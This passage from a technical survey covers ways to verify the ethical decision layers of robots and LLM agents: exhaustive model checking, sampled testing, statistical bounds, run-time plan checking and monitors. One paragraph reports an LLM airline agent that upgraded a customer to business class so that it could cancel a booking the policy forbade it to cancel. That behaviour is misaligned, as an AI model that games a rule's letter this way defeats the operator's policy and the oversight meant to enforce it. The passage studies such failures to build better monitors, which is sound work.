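An ethical layer that always picks the least harmful plan will pass its check even if every plan it receives would injure someone. A complete search of the planning model could show that no permitted plan for a given goal would injure anyone. This result would hold for any planner that obeys the model and, if the search included the goal, stops when it reaches that goal. Engineers could then change the planner's heuristics without repeating the search.

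Such a result could also reduce the number of inputs to check in the ethical layer. For example, with three plans and four labels, ruling out one label for every plan would cut the possible inputs from 4,096 to 512. The check would then depend on the planning model, its translation and the list of goals all being right.

The main obstacle is that the method needs an explicit planning model, which a learned planner or a simple heuristic like the NAO's may not have. Even with a model, an engineer still has to define "endangers a person" in terms of the model's states and resources, which is harder than defining an overlap on a data recorder.

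The work also recurs whenever the model changes. The Deep Space 1 team received new software every six to eight weeks and spent about half of its testing effort keeping up with changes to the model and interfaces. A tool like MAP makes retranslation easy, but SPIN has to search again each time, and the larger search for EO-1 took eight hours on eight processors and was still incomplete.

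## Testing sampled or chosen scenarios instead

Even with symmetry and a tighter environment, checking the NAO's ethical layer with five tasks would take about two months for each property. A tester could instead run the layer on a few hundred inputs and judge each choice it makes. In scenario-based testing, the tester picks the situations or has a computer generate them. The tests can include real motors, cameras and people, which an exhaustive search cannot. But they can miss a fault, and that risk depends largely on how many inputs trigger the fault.

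### How many random tests it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of all inputs, and the tester draws N inputs at random, each independently of the others. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all N tests miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N

If the chance p that a single test reveals the fault is 1%, a tester needs 299 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For small values of p, the number needed is close to 3/p.

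The table applies the formula to faults in the systems from earlier sections. It assumes that the tester draws every input with equal probability.

| Fault | Share of inputs affected | Random tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| NAO, two tasks: puts its orders before the human's safety | 2 in 9 | 12 |
| NAO, two tasks: picks the wrong task whenever all three distances tie | 1 in 27 | 80 |
| Two-plan aircraft: counts labels instead of ranking them | 1 in 16 | 47 |
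| NAO, three tasks: fails on a single input | 1 in 2,519,424 | about 7.5 million |

In the last two rows, random testing takes more work than trying every input once. The aircraft has only 16 inputs, but random testing needs 47 tests because it repeats some inputs before reaching others. Drawing without repeats removes this waste, but finding a single bad input with 95% probability still requires trying 95% of the list, or about 2.4 million inputs for the NAO.

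Exhaustive checking is most useful for a small component where one rare combination could do serious harm. AJPF checked all 216 two-task inputs in under a minute per property, so sampling them would save almost no time.

Sampling works best when there are too many scenarios to check them all but the fault appears in many of them. For example, the hypothetical layer that evaluates only the first three tasks on its list would pass the NAO's three-day check. But if a tester gives it five tasks in random order, the best one is fourth or fifth 40% of the time, so six tests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

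The tester would need to generate distances and times instead of comparisons, because random comparisons between five tasks would often contradict one another. The tester would also need a way to recognise a wrong choice, such as a second program that works out the best task independently.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Statistical model checking runs a model many times at random, checks a property on each run, and estimates the probability that the property holds. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a standard formula for the number of runs, known as the Okamoto or Hoeffding bound:

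N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error the tester will accept, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger one. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

The number of states does not appear in the formula. Each run gives only a pass or a fail, so testing is like tossing a coin to estimate its bias, and the number of runs needed depends on the precision required. A model with 10^100 states needs no more runs than a model with ten, although each run may take longer. The tester also doesn't have to store the states already visited. By comparison, *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) puts the typical limit of exhaustive probabilistic checking at about 10^8 states.

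Budde and colleagues call the bound sound but inefficient because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of each number of passes and fails. For the same error and confidence, it needs about 9,700 runs in the worst case. They also found that many tools use approximations that give wrong answers more often than stated. Some of these approximations are least reliable when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, and the failure rate of a good ethical layer should be close to 0.

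An error of 0.01 is also too large to measure rare failures. If a layer fails once in every 1,000 runs, the bound guarantees only that the estimate lies between zero and 1.1%. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs.

Fewer runs are enough if the tester only needs to know whether the layer meets some standard. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe a test that compares two hypotheses after every run and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough. If the tester wants to distinguish a layer that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of error either way, the test ends after 326 runs if every run passes, and a single failure adds about 250 more.

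### Where the samples come from

All of these estimates depend on how often each input comes up (the sampling distribution). The aircraft layer that counts labels fails on one input, where plan A only endangers a person and plan B only breaks a rule. That input comes up in 6.25% of tests if all 16 inputs are equally likely.

But suppose the real planner's plans endanger a person 1% of the time and break a rule 20% of the time, all independently. The bad input then has a probability of

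0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16%, and a tester who samples from that planner needs about 1,900 tests instead of 47. Nothing in the ethical layer has changed. If the team later installed a planner that took more risks, the measured failure rate, unlike an exhaustive proof, would no longer apply.

Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking cannot handle systems with nondeterministic choices. The stand-in planners used to check the NAO and the hole robot's engine consisted almost entirely of such choices. To use the statistical method, a team would first have to assign a probability to every possible set of plans. Those probabilities would be guesses for a new planner or for emergencies that have never happened.

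In importance sampling, the tester makes rare failures more common in the tests, then corrects the result for this change. In the aircraft example, a tester could draw all 16 inputs equally often and find the bad one in about 6.25% of tests. Its real probability is about 0.025 times as large, so multiplying by 0.025 gives back the estimate of 0.16%. The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the tester knows the real probabilities.

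### Covering every pair or triple of values

In combinatorial testing, the tester lists the factors that can vary and chooses a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors appears at least once. The method doesn't need probabilities, but it assumes that many faults depend on only one or two factors. For the two-plan aircraft, five tests cover all these combinations.

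| Test | A endangers person | A breaks rule | B endangers person | B breaks rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four combinations of yes and no appear in any two of the four label columns. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. The hole robot's engine has 16 yes/no outcomes and 65,536 inputs, but eight well-chosen tests cover every pair.

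These five tests would miss the label-counting fault, which appears only when the four answers are yes, no, no, yes. Covering every triple takes at least eight tests, and exactly two sets of eight do it. One contains all the inputs with an even number of yeses, and the other contains all those with an odd number. Only the even set includes the input that triggers the fault, so a tester who picked one of the sets without knowing about the fault would have a 50% chance of finding it.

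Pair testing is a poor fit for ethical rankings. A ranking compares all the labels on one plan with all the labels on another, and the less serious labels matter only when the more serious ones tie. Many faults will therefore depend on several values at once, like the bug that pair tests missed on Deep Space 1. Pair testing is probably more useful for the settings around the ethical layer, such as sensor modes and start-up conditions.

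### Scenarios with a known right answer

People can also choose a scenario because they already know what the system should do in it. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of properties. The first kind tests whether a program correctly implements its ethical theory, and the second uses specific scenarios to test whether the rules are the right ones. In slides from 2021, Dennis divides the subject more finely, using "sanity checking" for general demands, such as legal limits and overriding safety concerns, and "scenario probing" for checks on what the system does in particular cases.

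A team can turn one chosen scenario into many tests by fixing the part that determines the right answer and having a model checker vary everything else. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) does this with JUNO, a BDI agent for a smart home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. JUNO's values change with the context. For example, being able to see normally has a value of 10, but at night it has no value.

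The team used AJPF to prove this property:

□ (B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

D means that the agent attempts an action, so the property requires that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. AJPF checked every combination of the facts that determine the context and every sequence of changes to them. The property held for a utilitarian version of the agent, which adds up the value of an action's consequences, and for a Kantian version, which rejects actions that use a person merely as a means. Dennis and colleagues don't report state counts or running times, but the search may have been small, since six yes/no facts such as fire, night and noise have only 64 combinations.

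A house that evacuated its residents every evening would also satisfy this property. This is a realistic worry because the Kantian rule only vetoes actions, and on a quiet evening it permits both evacuating and turning on the lights. The team avoided the problem by using the utilitarian rule to choose among the permitted actions. A second property, forbidding evacuation when there is no fire, would check for this directly.

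Another version of the smart home failed to evacuate during a fire. It followed the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects but never allows a harm to be the means to a good result. Dennis and Fisher describe a simplified model in which having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10. When a fire starts in the dark, the house has to produce this chain of events:

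1. The lights come on (−1).
2. People can see.
3. They leave when the house starts an evacuation.
4. They are safe (+10).

The total is 9, so a utilitarian house would evacuate. But the double-effect rule forbids the whole plan because the lights, which have a negative value, are one of the means of getting people to safety. A house following that rule leaves its residents in the fire to avoid a trivial harm.

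In daylight, people can see without the lights, so the model allows the evacuation. A tester who tried only a daytime fire would miss the problem, but a check of the fire property across all contexts would find it. The designers had not expected this result and at first could not agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The cost would then be a side effect of the evacuation instead of a means to it.

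Each value in the model looks sensible by itself, so the residents could easily have approved it. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could re-check itself against a set of standard scenarios and report any conflict.

### A robot that hands over table legs

The checks of JUNO, the NAO and the aircraft all took the agent's beliefs as given. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool wanted evidence about a whole robot, including its sensors and movements. Their robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body that passes parts to a person assembling a table. The robot should let go of a part only if the person is looking at the part, has a hand on or near it, and is taking its weight.

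Random tests of a robot that hands objects to people often fail to reach the point where it releases the object. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) ran 100 simulations with random human behaviour and another 100 that always began by activating the robot. The robot did not release the object in any of the 200, because that required the simulated person to do several things in the right order. The team then used a model checker to find routes through a simplified model of the handover, and turned these into four tests. The robot released the object in three of them.

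The random tests also found a case that nobody had planned for and that the four directed tests missed. Sometimes the simulated person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before the robot reached a decision.

In a later study, *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) compared three ways of generating tests. One was random, one used routes from a model checker, and one used BDI agents to play the person, the sensors and the robot. Each method produced 160 tests in which the person could ask for up to four table legs. The last two rows of the table count only the tests in which the situation arose and the monitoring software gave a verdict.

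| | Random | Model checker | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of human and robot behaviour reached, out of 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Broke the rule against releasing a leg to an unready person | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
| Closed its hand too near the person | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the BDI agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only their tests exposed a breach of the rule about unready people. Two failures are weak evidence for this. If the true failure rate were 2 in 65 for every method, 24 random tests would have missed the breach 47% of the time. The random tests were also much better at making the robot close its hand too near the person. Each method samples the robot's behaviour from a different distribution, and no method was best at everything.

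The choice of method mattered less for common faults. The same study tested a simulated home-care robot that fell over when it collided with a dog and had no enforced speed limit. Each of the three methods found violations of all four requirements in 50 tests.

### Three estimates of the same success rate

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, estimated how often BERT 2 completes a handover when the person cooperates. They used the probabilistic model checker PRISM, a physical simulation, and 100 handover trials, ten with each of ten volunteers.

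| | First estimate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | 87.8% |
| Trials with people | 88% | 88% |

The first PRISM model was too optimistic because it left out the chance of the robot dropping the object, and it let the sensors retry until they gave the right reading. The simulation was too pessimistic because the simulated robot lost its grip in about 20% of runs, while the real robot's grip failed in 3 of 100 attempts when the team tested it separately.

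The final agreement is less impressive than it looks because the team used failure rates from the trials to correct both the model and the simulation. The robot succeeded in 88 of 100 independent attempts, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 80% to 94%. That interval leaves a good deal of uncertainty, but it is enough to show that the robot met the team's 60% target for a research prototype and missed its 95% target for a factory.

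The comparison is more informative about what each method could detect.

| | Model checking | 500 simulations | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program crashes | absent until the team added it | 1 crash | no crashes |
| Robot starts too fast | no speeds in the model | 63 failures | 20 failures in 98 |
| Robot keeps hold if the person is not ready | proved for the model | 53 passes in 53 | never arose |
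| Hand moves slowly near the person | no speeds in the model | never arose | 90 passes in 90 |

The crash happened when the software that plans the robot's movements failed to respond in time. If the real robot crashed at the same rate, a set of 100 trials would have an 82% chance of missing the crash. Webster and colleagues note that the crash may never happen on the real robot, because the computing load may differ. They still added it to the PRISM model, where they could work out its effect on the other requirements.

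Model checking was much faster than simulation. The final model had 15,623 states, and PRISM built it in about 70 seconds and checked each requirement in less than a minute. The 500 simulations took about 69 seconds each, or nearly ten hours if the team ran them one after another. But PRISM could only check hazards that someone had thought to include in the model. The simulation and the trials revealed dropped objects and excessive speed because they included physical movement.

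### Evidence from driving

Self-driving cars are the extreme case of testing a whole system by sampling. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far they would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile. By the formula for missed faults, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

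If the software changed during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count. The miles also have to be driven in conditions like those in which the cars will operate, so a perfect record on dry roads in Arizona would be weak evidence of how the cars would perform in snow.

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. The mileage was too low to show whether the death rate alone was lower, because drivers with the average American death rate would have a 54% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

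Regulators can use evidence other than mileage. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with tests in chosen traffic scenarios. Manufacturers can run some of these tests in simulation, but they must show that the simulation is credible. They must also report safety problems after the vehicles go into service.

Chosen scenarios can cover dangerous situations that seldom occur in ordinary driving, but somebody has to think of them. A team can avoid that problem for a small decision component by checking every combination of inputs. If a car's ethical layer chose between two emergency manoeuvres with four yes/no labels each, AJPF could probably check all 256 possible inputs in about half a minute. Ordinary driving might never produce some of those combinations, even over hundreds of millions of miles. The team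 would still need road and track tests to find out whether the cameras assign the right labels and whether the car can carry out the chosen manoeuvre in time.

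## Checking each plan when it is produced

The checks and tests described so far happen before a system is used, so they have to allow for plans that may never come up. A system can instead check each plan just before carrying it out. Suppose a robot can take any of four actions at each of ten steps. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, but a plan is only one of them, and checking it means following ten steps. The total work depends on how many plans the planner produces and how long they are. At 100 plans a day, the robot would take almost 29 years to produce 1,048,576 plans.

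The saving is even larger for an ethical layer. When the NAO chose among five tasks, its comparisons could have come out in about 2 × 10^20 ways. To check that choice, a second program would need only 20 comparisons, because it would compare the chosen task with each of the other four on five measures. The second program should not share code with the NAO's ethical layer, or it might make the same mistake.

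Plans that branch take more computation to check. If each of the ten steps can succeed or fail, and the plan continues differently in each case, it has 2^10 = 1,024 paths. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that exhaustively checking models built from language-model plans becomes intractable as the plans grow longer and use more terms. This is a problem for plans with many branches or unpredictable surroundings, but not for a fixed list of steps with predictable results, which passes through only one state per step.

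### Turning a written plan into a formal model

Language models can write plans in ordinary prose, which a model checker cannot read. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model translate each plan into a model for the symbolic checker NuSMV.

Suppose a care robot has no key and receives the plan "unlock the cabinet, then take out the medicine". The translation has four steps:

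1. Each fact becomes a yes/no variable. Here the facts are that the robot has the key, that the cabinet is unlocked and that the robot has the medicine.
2. The starting situation gives each variable its first value, which is "no" for all three.
3. Each action becomes a rule with conditions and effects. Unlocking works only if the robot has the key, and taking the medicine works only if the cabinet is unlocked.
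4. An extra variable, the stage, makes the actions happen in the order of the plan.

The language model also writes the goal as a property, here ◇ has_medicine. Without the key, neither action changes anything, so NuSMV returns a run in which the robot never gets the medicine.

The plans came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems for testing language models. Ramani and colleagues simplified it so that each plan was either valid or invalid. They tried two of OpenAI's language models and also asked each one to judge the plans without NuSMV. The table converts their percentages into results per 1,000 plans.

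| | Invalid plans passed | Valid plans rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, judging directly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translating for NuSMV | 3 | 36 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 12 | 185 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, translating for NuSMV | 115 | 199 | 346 |

The paper gives GPT-5 with NuSMV an accuracy of 95.89%, but that figure excludes plans with no verdict. Counting those as failures lowers it to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.59% of the time and took about a third as long.

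Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal method because a direct judgement comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies to the model that GPT-5 wrote, which may not match the plan. The stronger argument for the formal method is that an engineer can inspect the model and the counterexample that comes with a rejected plan.

### Errors of translation and errors of checking

NuSMV probably caused almost none of these errors. The paper describes bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples only up to a chosen length. This could miss a longer counterexample in a system that runs forever, but for a ten-step plan, a bound that goes past the tenth step is enough.

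Some translation errors are easier to notice than others. When the language model makes a mistake in NuSMV's syntax, the checker gives no verdict, so the failure is obvious. But if the model leaves out the rule that unlocking needs a key, NuSMV passes a plan that will not work. The team could count such errors only because PlanBench supplies the right answers, which a robot in use would not have.

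A faulty model can also produce the right verdict by luck, in which case even the accuracy figures don't reflect the fault. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully matching the plan's intent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents in the physical world, treats the accuracy of these models as unresolved.

Later language models probably make fewer translation errors than GPT-5. Another way to reduce these errors is to have people write the rules once, instead of having a language model write them again for every plan. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. A validator approves a plan only if it follows the puzzle's rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out any of the invalid plans GPT-4 writes.

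An ethical check needs more than either of these. The property ◇ has_medicine would hold for a plan that knocked over a patient on the way to the cabinet. To rule out such a plan, somebody would have to add a variable for harm to the patient, a rule specifying which actions cause it, and a property that forbids it.

### Plans with no list to work through

A planner that writes prose can word its plans in endlessly many ways, so an exhaustive check is possible only if something first reduces each plan to a fixed set of labels. With four yes/no labels, for example, AJPF could check the ethical layer the same way it checked the hole robot's engine.

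An exhaustive check of the ethical layer is therefore still possible when the planner is a language model. But the check does not cover the labelling, which has to be done again for each plan. Suppose the planner proposes taking away a patient's walking frame for cleaning, and the labelling program does not mark this as a danger to a person. The ethical layer may choose the plan, and a second program that reads the same labels will not detect the error.

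A system can use one program to write the plan and another to write the conditions for judging it. *As You Wish* (2026) does this for farm robots, using a dedicated language model to write the logic for the check. This should help when the planner misreads an instruction, although two similar language models might misread it in the same way.

### Delays and failures in recent systems

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured such checks on language-model agents that handle airline bookings, shop orders and computer files. The language model writes its plan in a small programming language instead of prose. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that the plan cannot get stuck, uses each tool correctly and obeys company policy on every branch. For example, before cancelling a booking, the agent must confirm that no flight in it has been flown. If the proof fails,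 the language model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

When GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, wrote plans for the airline tasks, Dafny verified 48.5% of plans at the first attempt and 65 of 68 within the limit. The planner could use a library of procedures that the team had already verified. Without this library, only 38 of 60 plans passed. Across the four language models tested, the median planning time ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, and 99% of turns took less than eight seconds. These times combine writing the plan and checking it with Dafny.

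A proof about the plan did little by itself to stop the agents from breaking rules, because the language model that carries out the plan can depart from it. The table shows how many times the agents broke a rule in 50 airline tasks.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, no check | 13 | 27 |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 10 | 24 |
| Plan checked, with the library | 12 | 22 |
| Plan checked, with the library and a monitor on every action | 0 | 0 |

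The monitor compares each proposed action with the rules and blocks any that would break one. He and colleagues report no violations in 207 tasks with any of the four language models. The monitor enforces the same formal rules that the team used to count violations, which makes this result less surprising. While auditing the results, the team found and corrected rules that it had written wrongly or left out.

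One of the paper's examples shows how an agent could satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. The airline allows certain cancellations only for business-class bookings, and an agent without a monitor upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the booking. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their two formal rules on cancellation would apparently allow it if the agent confirmed that no flight had been flown and looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

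Other recent checks have also left some failures. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the RoboGuard system reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out under deliberate attack from over 92% to below 3%. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a robot arm arranged coloured blocks, and planning took 3.4 to 30 seconds per call, depending on the method. The method whose plans were always correct took 24 seconds, and the arm still failed to carry out 16.7% of its tasks. Verify2Act predicts a plan's results with a learned model of the world, so its approval does not prove that the plan is correct.

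### A model checker in the control loop

A delay of several seconds is tolerable in a conversation about a flight, but a moving robot has to decide much faster. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023) describes an early attempt in which compiling the model took about 3 seconds and verifying it took about 20 milliseconds. Chandler (2025), in *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving*, avoided the compilation delay by writing a small checker that runs on the robot.

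The checker tests the property that no safe series of turns and straight sections leads to open ground, and a counterexample serves as the plan, as in the SPIN searches of the rover model. The robot's model has a fixed structure of 15 states, such as "turned left" and "turned left and driven forward". When the robot meets an obstacle, readings from its laser scanner determine which states count as safe or open, and the checker then searches the model.

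A second version steers the robot around an obstacle to a goal. Its model has only six states, but the robot runs the check repeatedly, simulating each section of the route before it plans the next. All times are in milliseconds.

| What the robot plans | States in the model | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps to open ground | 15 | 6.6 | 14.1 |
| Three steps to open ground | 15 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
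| Four steps to open ground | 15 | 11.5 | 21.6 |
| Route to a goal, limited depth | 6 | 35.5 | 83.7 |
| Route to a goal, no limit | 6 | 57.4 | 120.3 |

On average, every version met Chandler's hard deadline of 100 milliseconds, but the longest run without a depth limit exceeded it by a fifth. A hard deadline allows no exceptions, so this contradicts Chandler's conclusion that every version met it. With model checking, the robot reached the goal without a collision in all 60 runs, 30 with a depth limit and 30 without. A simpler planner reached the goal in 13 of 30 runs and had 14 collisions.

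The search needed only about 3 kilobytes of memory. AJPF is too slow for this job. Its best recorded speed on the NAO was 28 states a second, so even 15 states would take about half a second. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF runs before the agent is deployed and so does not slow it down.

Chandler's models can be this small because they describe only a few manoeuvres around nearby obstacles, and he says the method will not scale beyond the task it was designed for. By his definitions, the scanner readings can produce at most 144 different labellings of the 15 states. An engineer could therefore work out all the answers in advance and store them in a table, though the robot would still have to turn its scanner readings into the right labels.

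### Watching the assumptions of an earlier check

A run-time monitor can also support a completed exhaustive check. It reads events from the running system and reports any that break a stated rule. *RV4JaCa* (2022) describes this as lighter than model checking because the monitor follows only what the system is currently doing.

Exhaustive checks often rest on assumptions about the planner or its surroundings. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that nobody can confirm assumptions about the surroundings until the system is in them, so a monitor has to check them after deployment. The monitor can also be wrong, because the software that reads the inputs may change their format before they reach it, so the team also verified that an alarm would correspond to a real breach.

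For the NAO, a monitor could look for circular comparisons, which were assumed not to occur in the three-task check. With five tasks, it would have to examine only ten groups of three. An even simpler monitor could count the tasks. It would have raised an alarm in all three rescue trials, because each had more tasks than the proof covered.

A team can calculate the assumptions required for a proof instead of guessing them. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for systems that contain a neural network, which is too complex to check directly. The method analyses the rest of the system and finds the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees the property. A monitor then compares the real outputs with that condition.

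For the two-plan aircraft that wrongly counts labels, the weakest assumption is that the one input it gets wrong never occurs. A monitor could watch for that input and raise an alarm before the aircraft acts, but correcting the program would be better.

The right response to an alarm depends on which assumption failed. Soteria abandons the task if a result breaks the tool's stated guarantee, because the proof about the plan relied on that guarantee. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combined a monitor with a design verified in UPPAAL, and kept the system safe in some environments that the original assumptions did not cover.

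In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose that a Mars rover replace an action that keeps failing, have a planner patch the affected plans, and check the new version with AJPF before continuing. The proposal includes no measurements. The NAO's two-task check took about 45 seconds per property, and some satellite checks took over an hour. A rover could perhaps wait that long, but a drone in flight usually could not. Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop where learning from failure would be unsafe, as with drones.

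Running a monitor takes little time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AgentSpec, a language for writing monitor rules, adds milliseconds per rule. The median step took about 1 second with Soteria's monitor and about 2.5 seconds without it, because blocking a bad action early saved the agent from recovering later.

A monitor cannot make up for every change in the system. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) argues that advance checks are not enough for agents that learn new rules, and builds the monitoring into the agent. EO-1's engineers instead wrote their monitor separately.

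### When no plan passes

A check at run time can reject a bad plan, but it cannot show in advance that the planner will find a good one. Searching the planning model beforehand can sometimes show this. Retrying is not a reliable substitute. If each of Soteria's attempts had an independent 48.5% chance of success, fewer than 1% of plans would have remained unverified after eight retries. The actual figure was 3 in 68, or 4.4%, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others.

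Systems handle this situation differently. Soteria carries out the best partly verified plan and relies on its monitor to block forbidden actions. Verify2Act allows two new plans, then carries out the last one even if it is unverified. In a small pilot of *VReAct* (2026), a language model acting as judge rejected all five plans it saw, and the system answered each question as a single task instead. This fallback probably did no harm, because across the pilot only 1 of 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of 15 runs without one.

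For a robot, doing nothing may be the worst choice. If the NAO stood still whenever a monitor raised an alarm, it would let the human walk into danger. In Ethan's low-fuel emergency, a filter that rejected every plan with a risk of damage, instead of ranking the plans, would rule out both the road and the field, and the aircraft would stay in the air until its fuel ran out.

The fallback therefore has to be acceptable in every situation where the system might need it. Engineers can choose it in advance, so they can check it more thoroughly than a plan produced at run time. If the fallback is an emergency landing, for example, a model checker could search a model of the aircraft for states from which it could not land safely.
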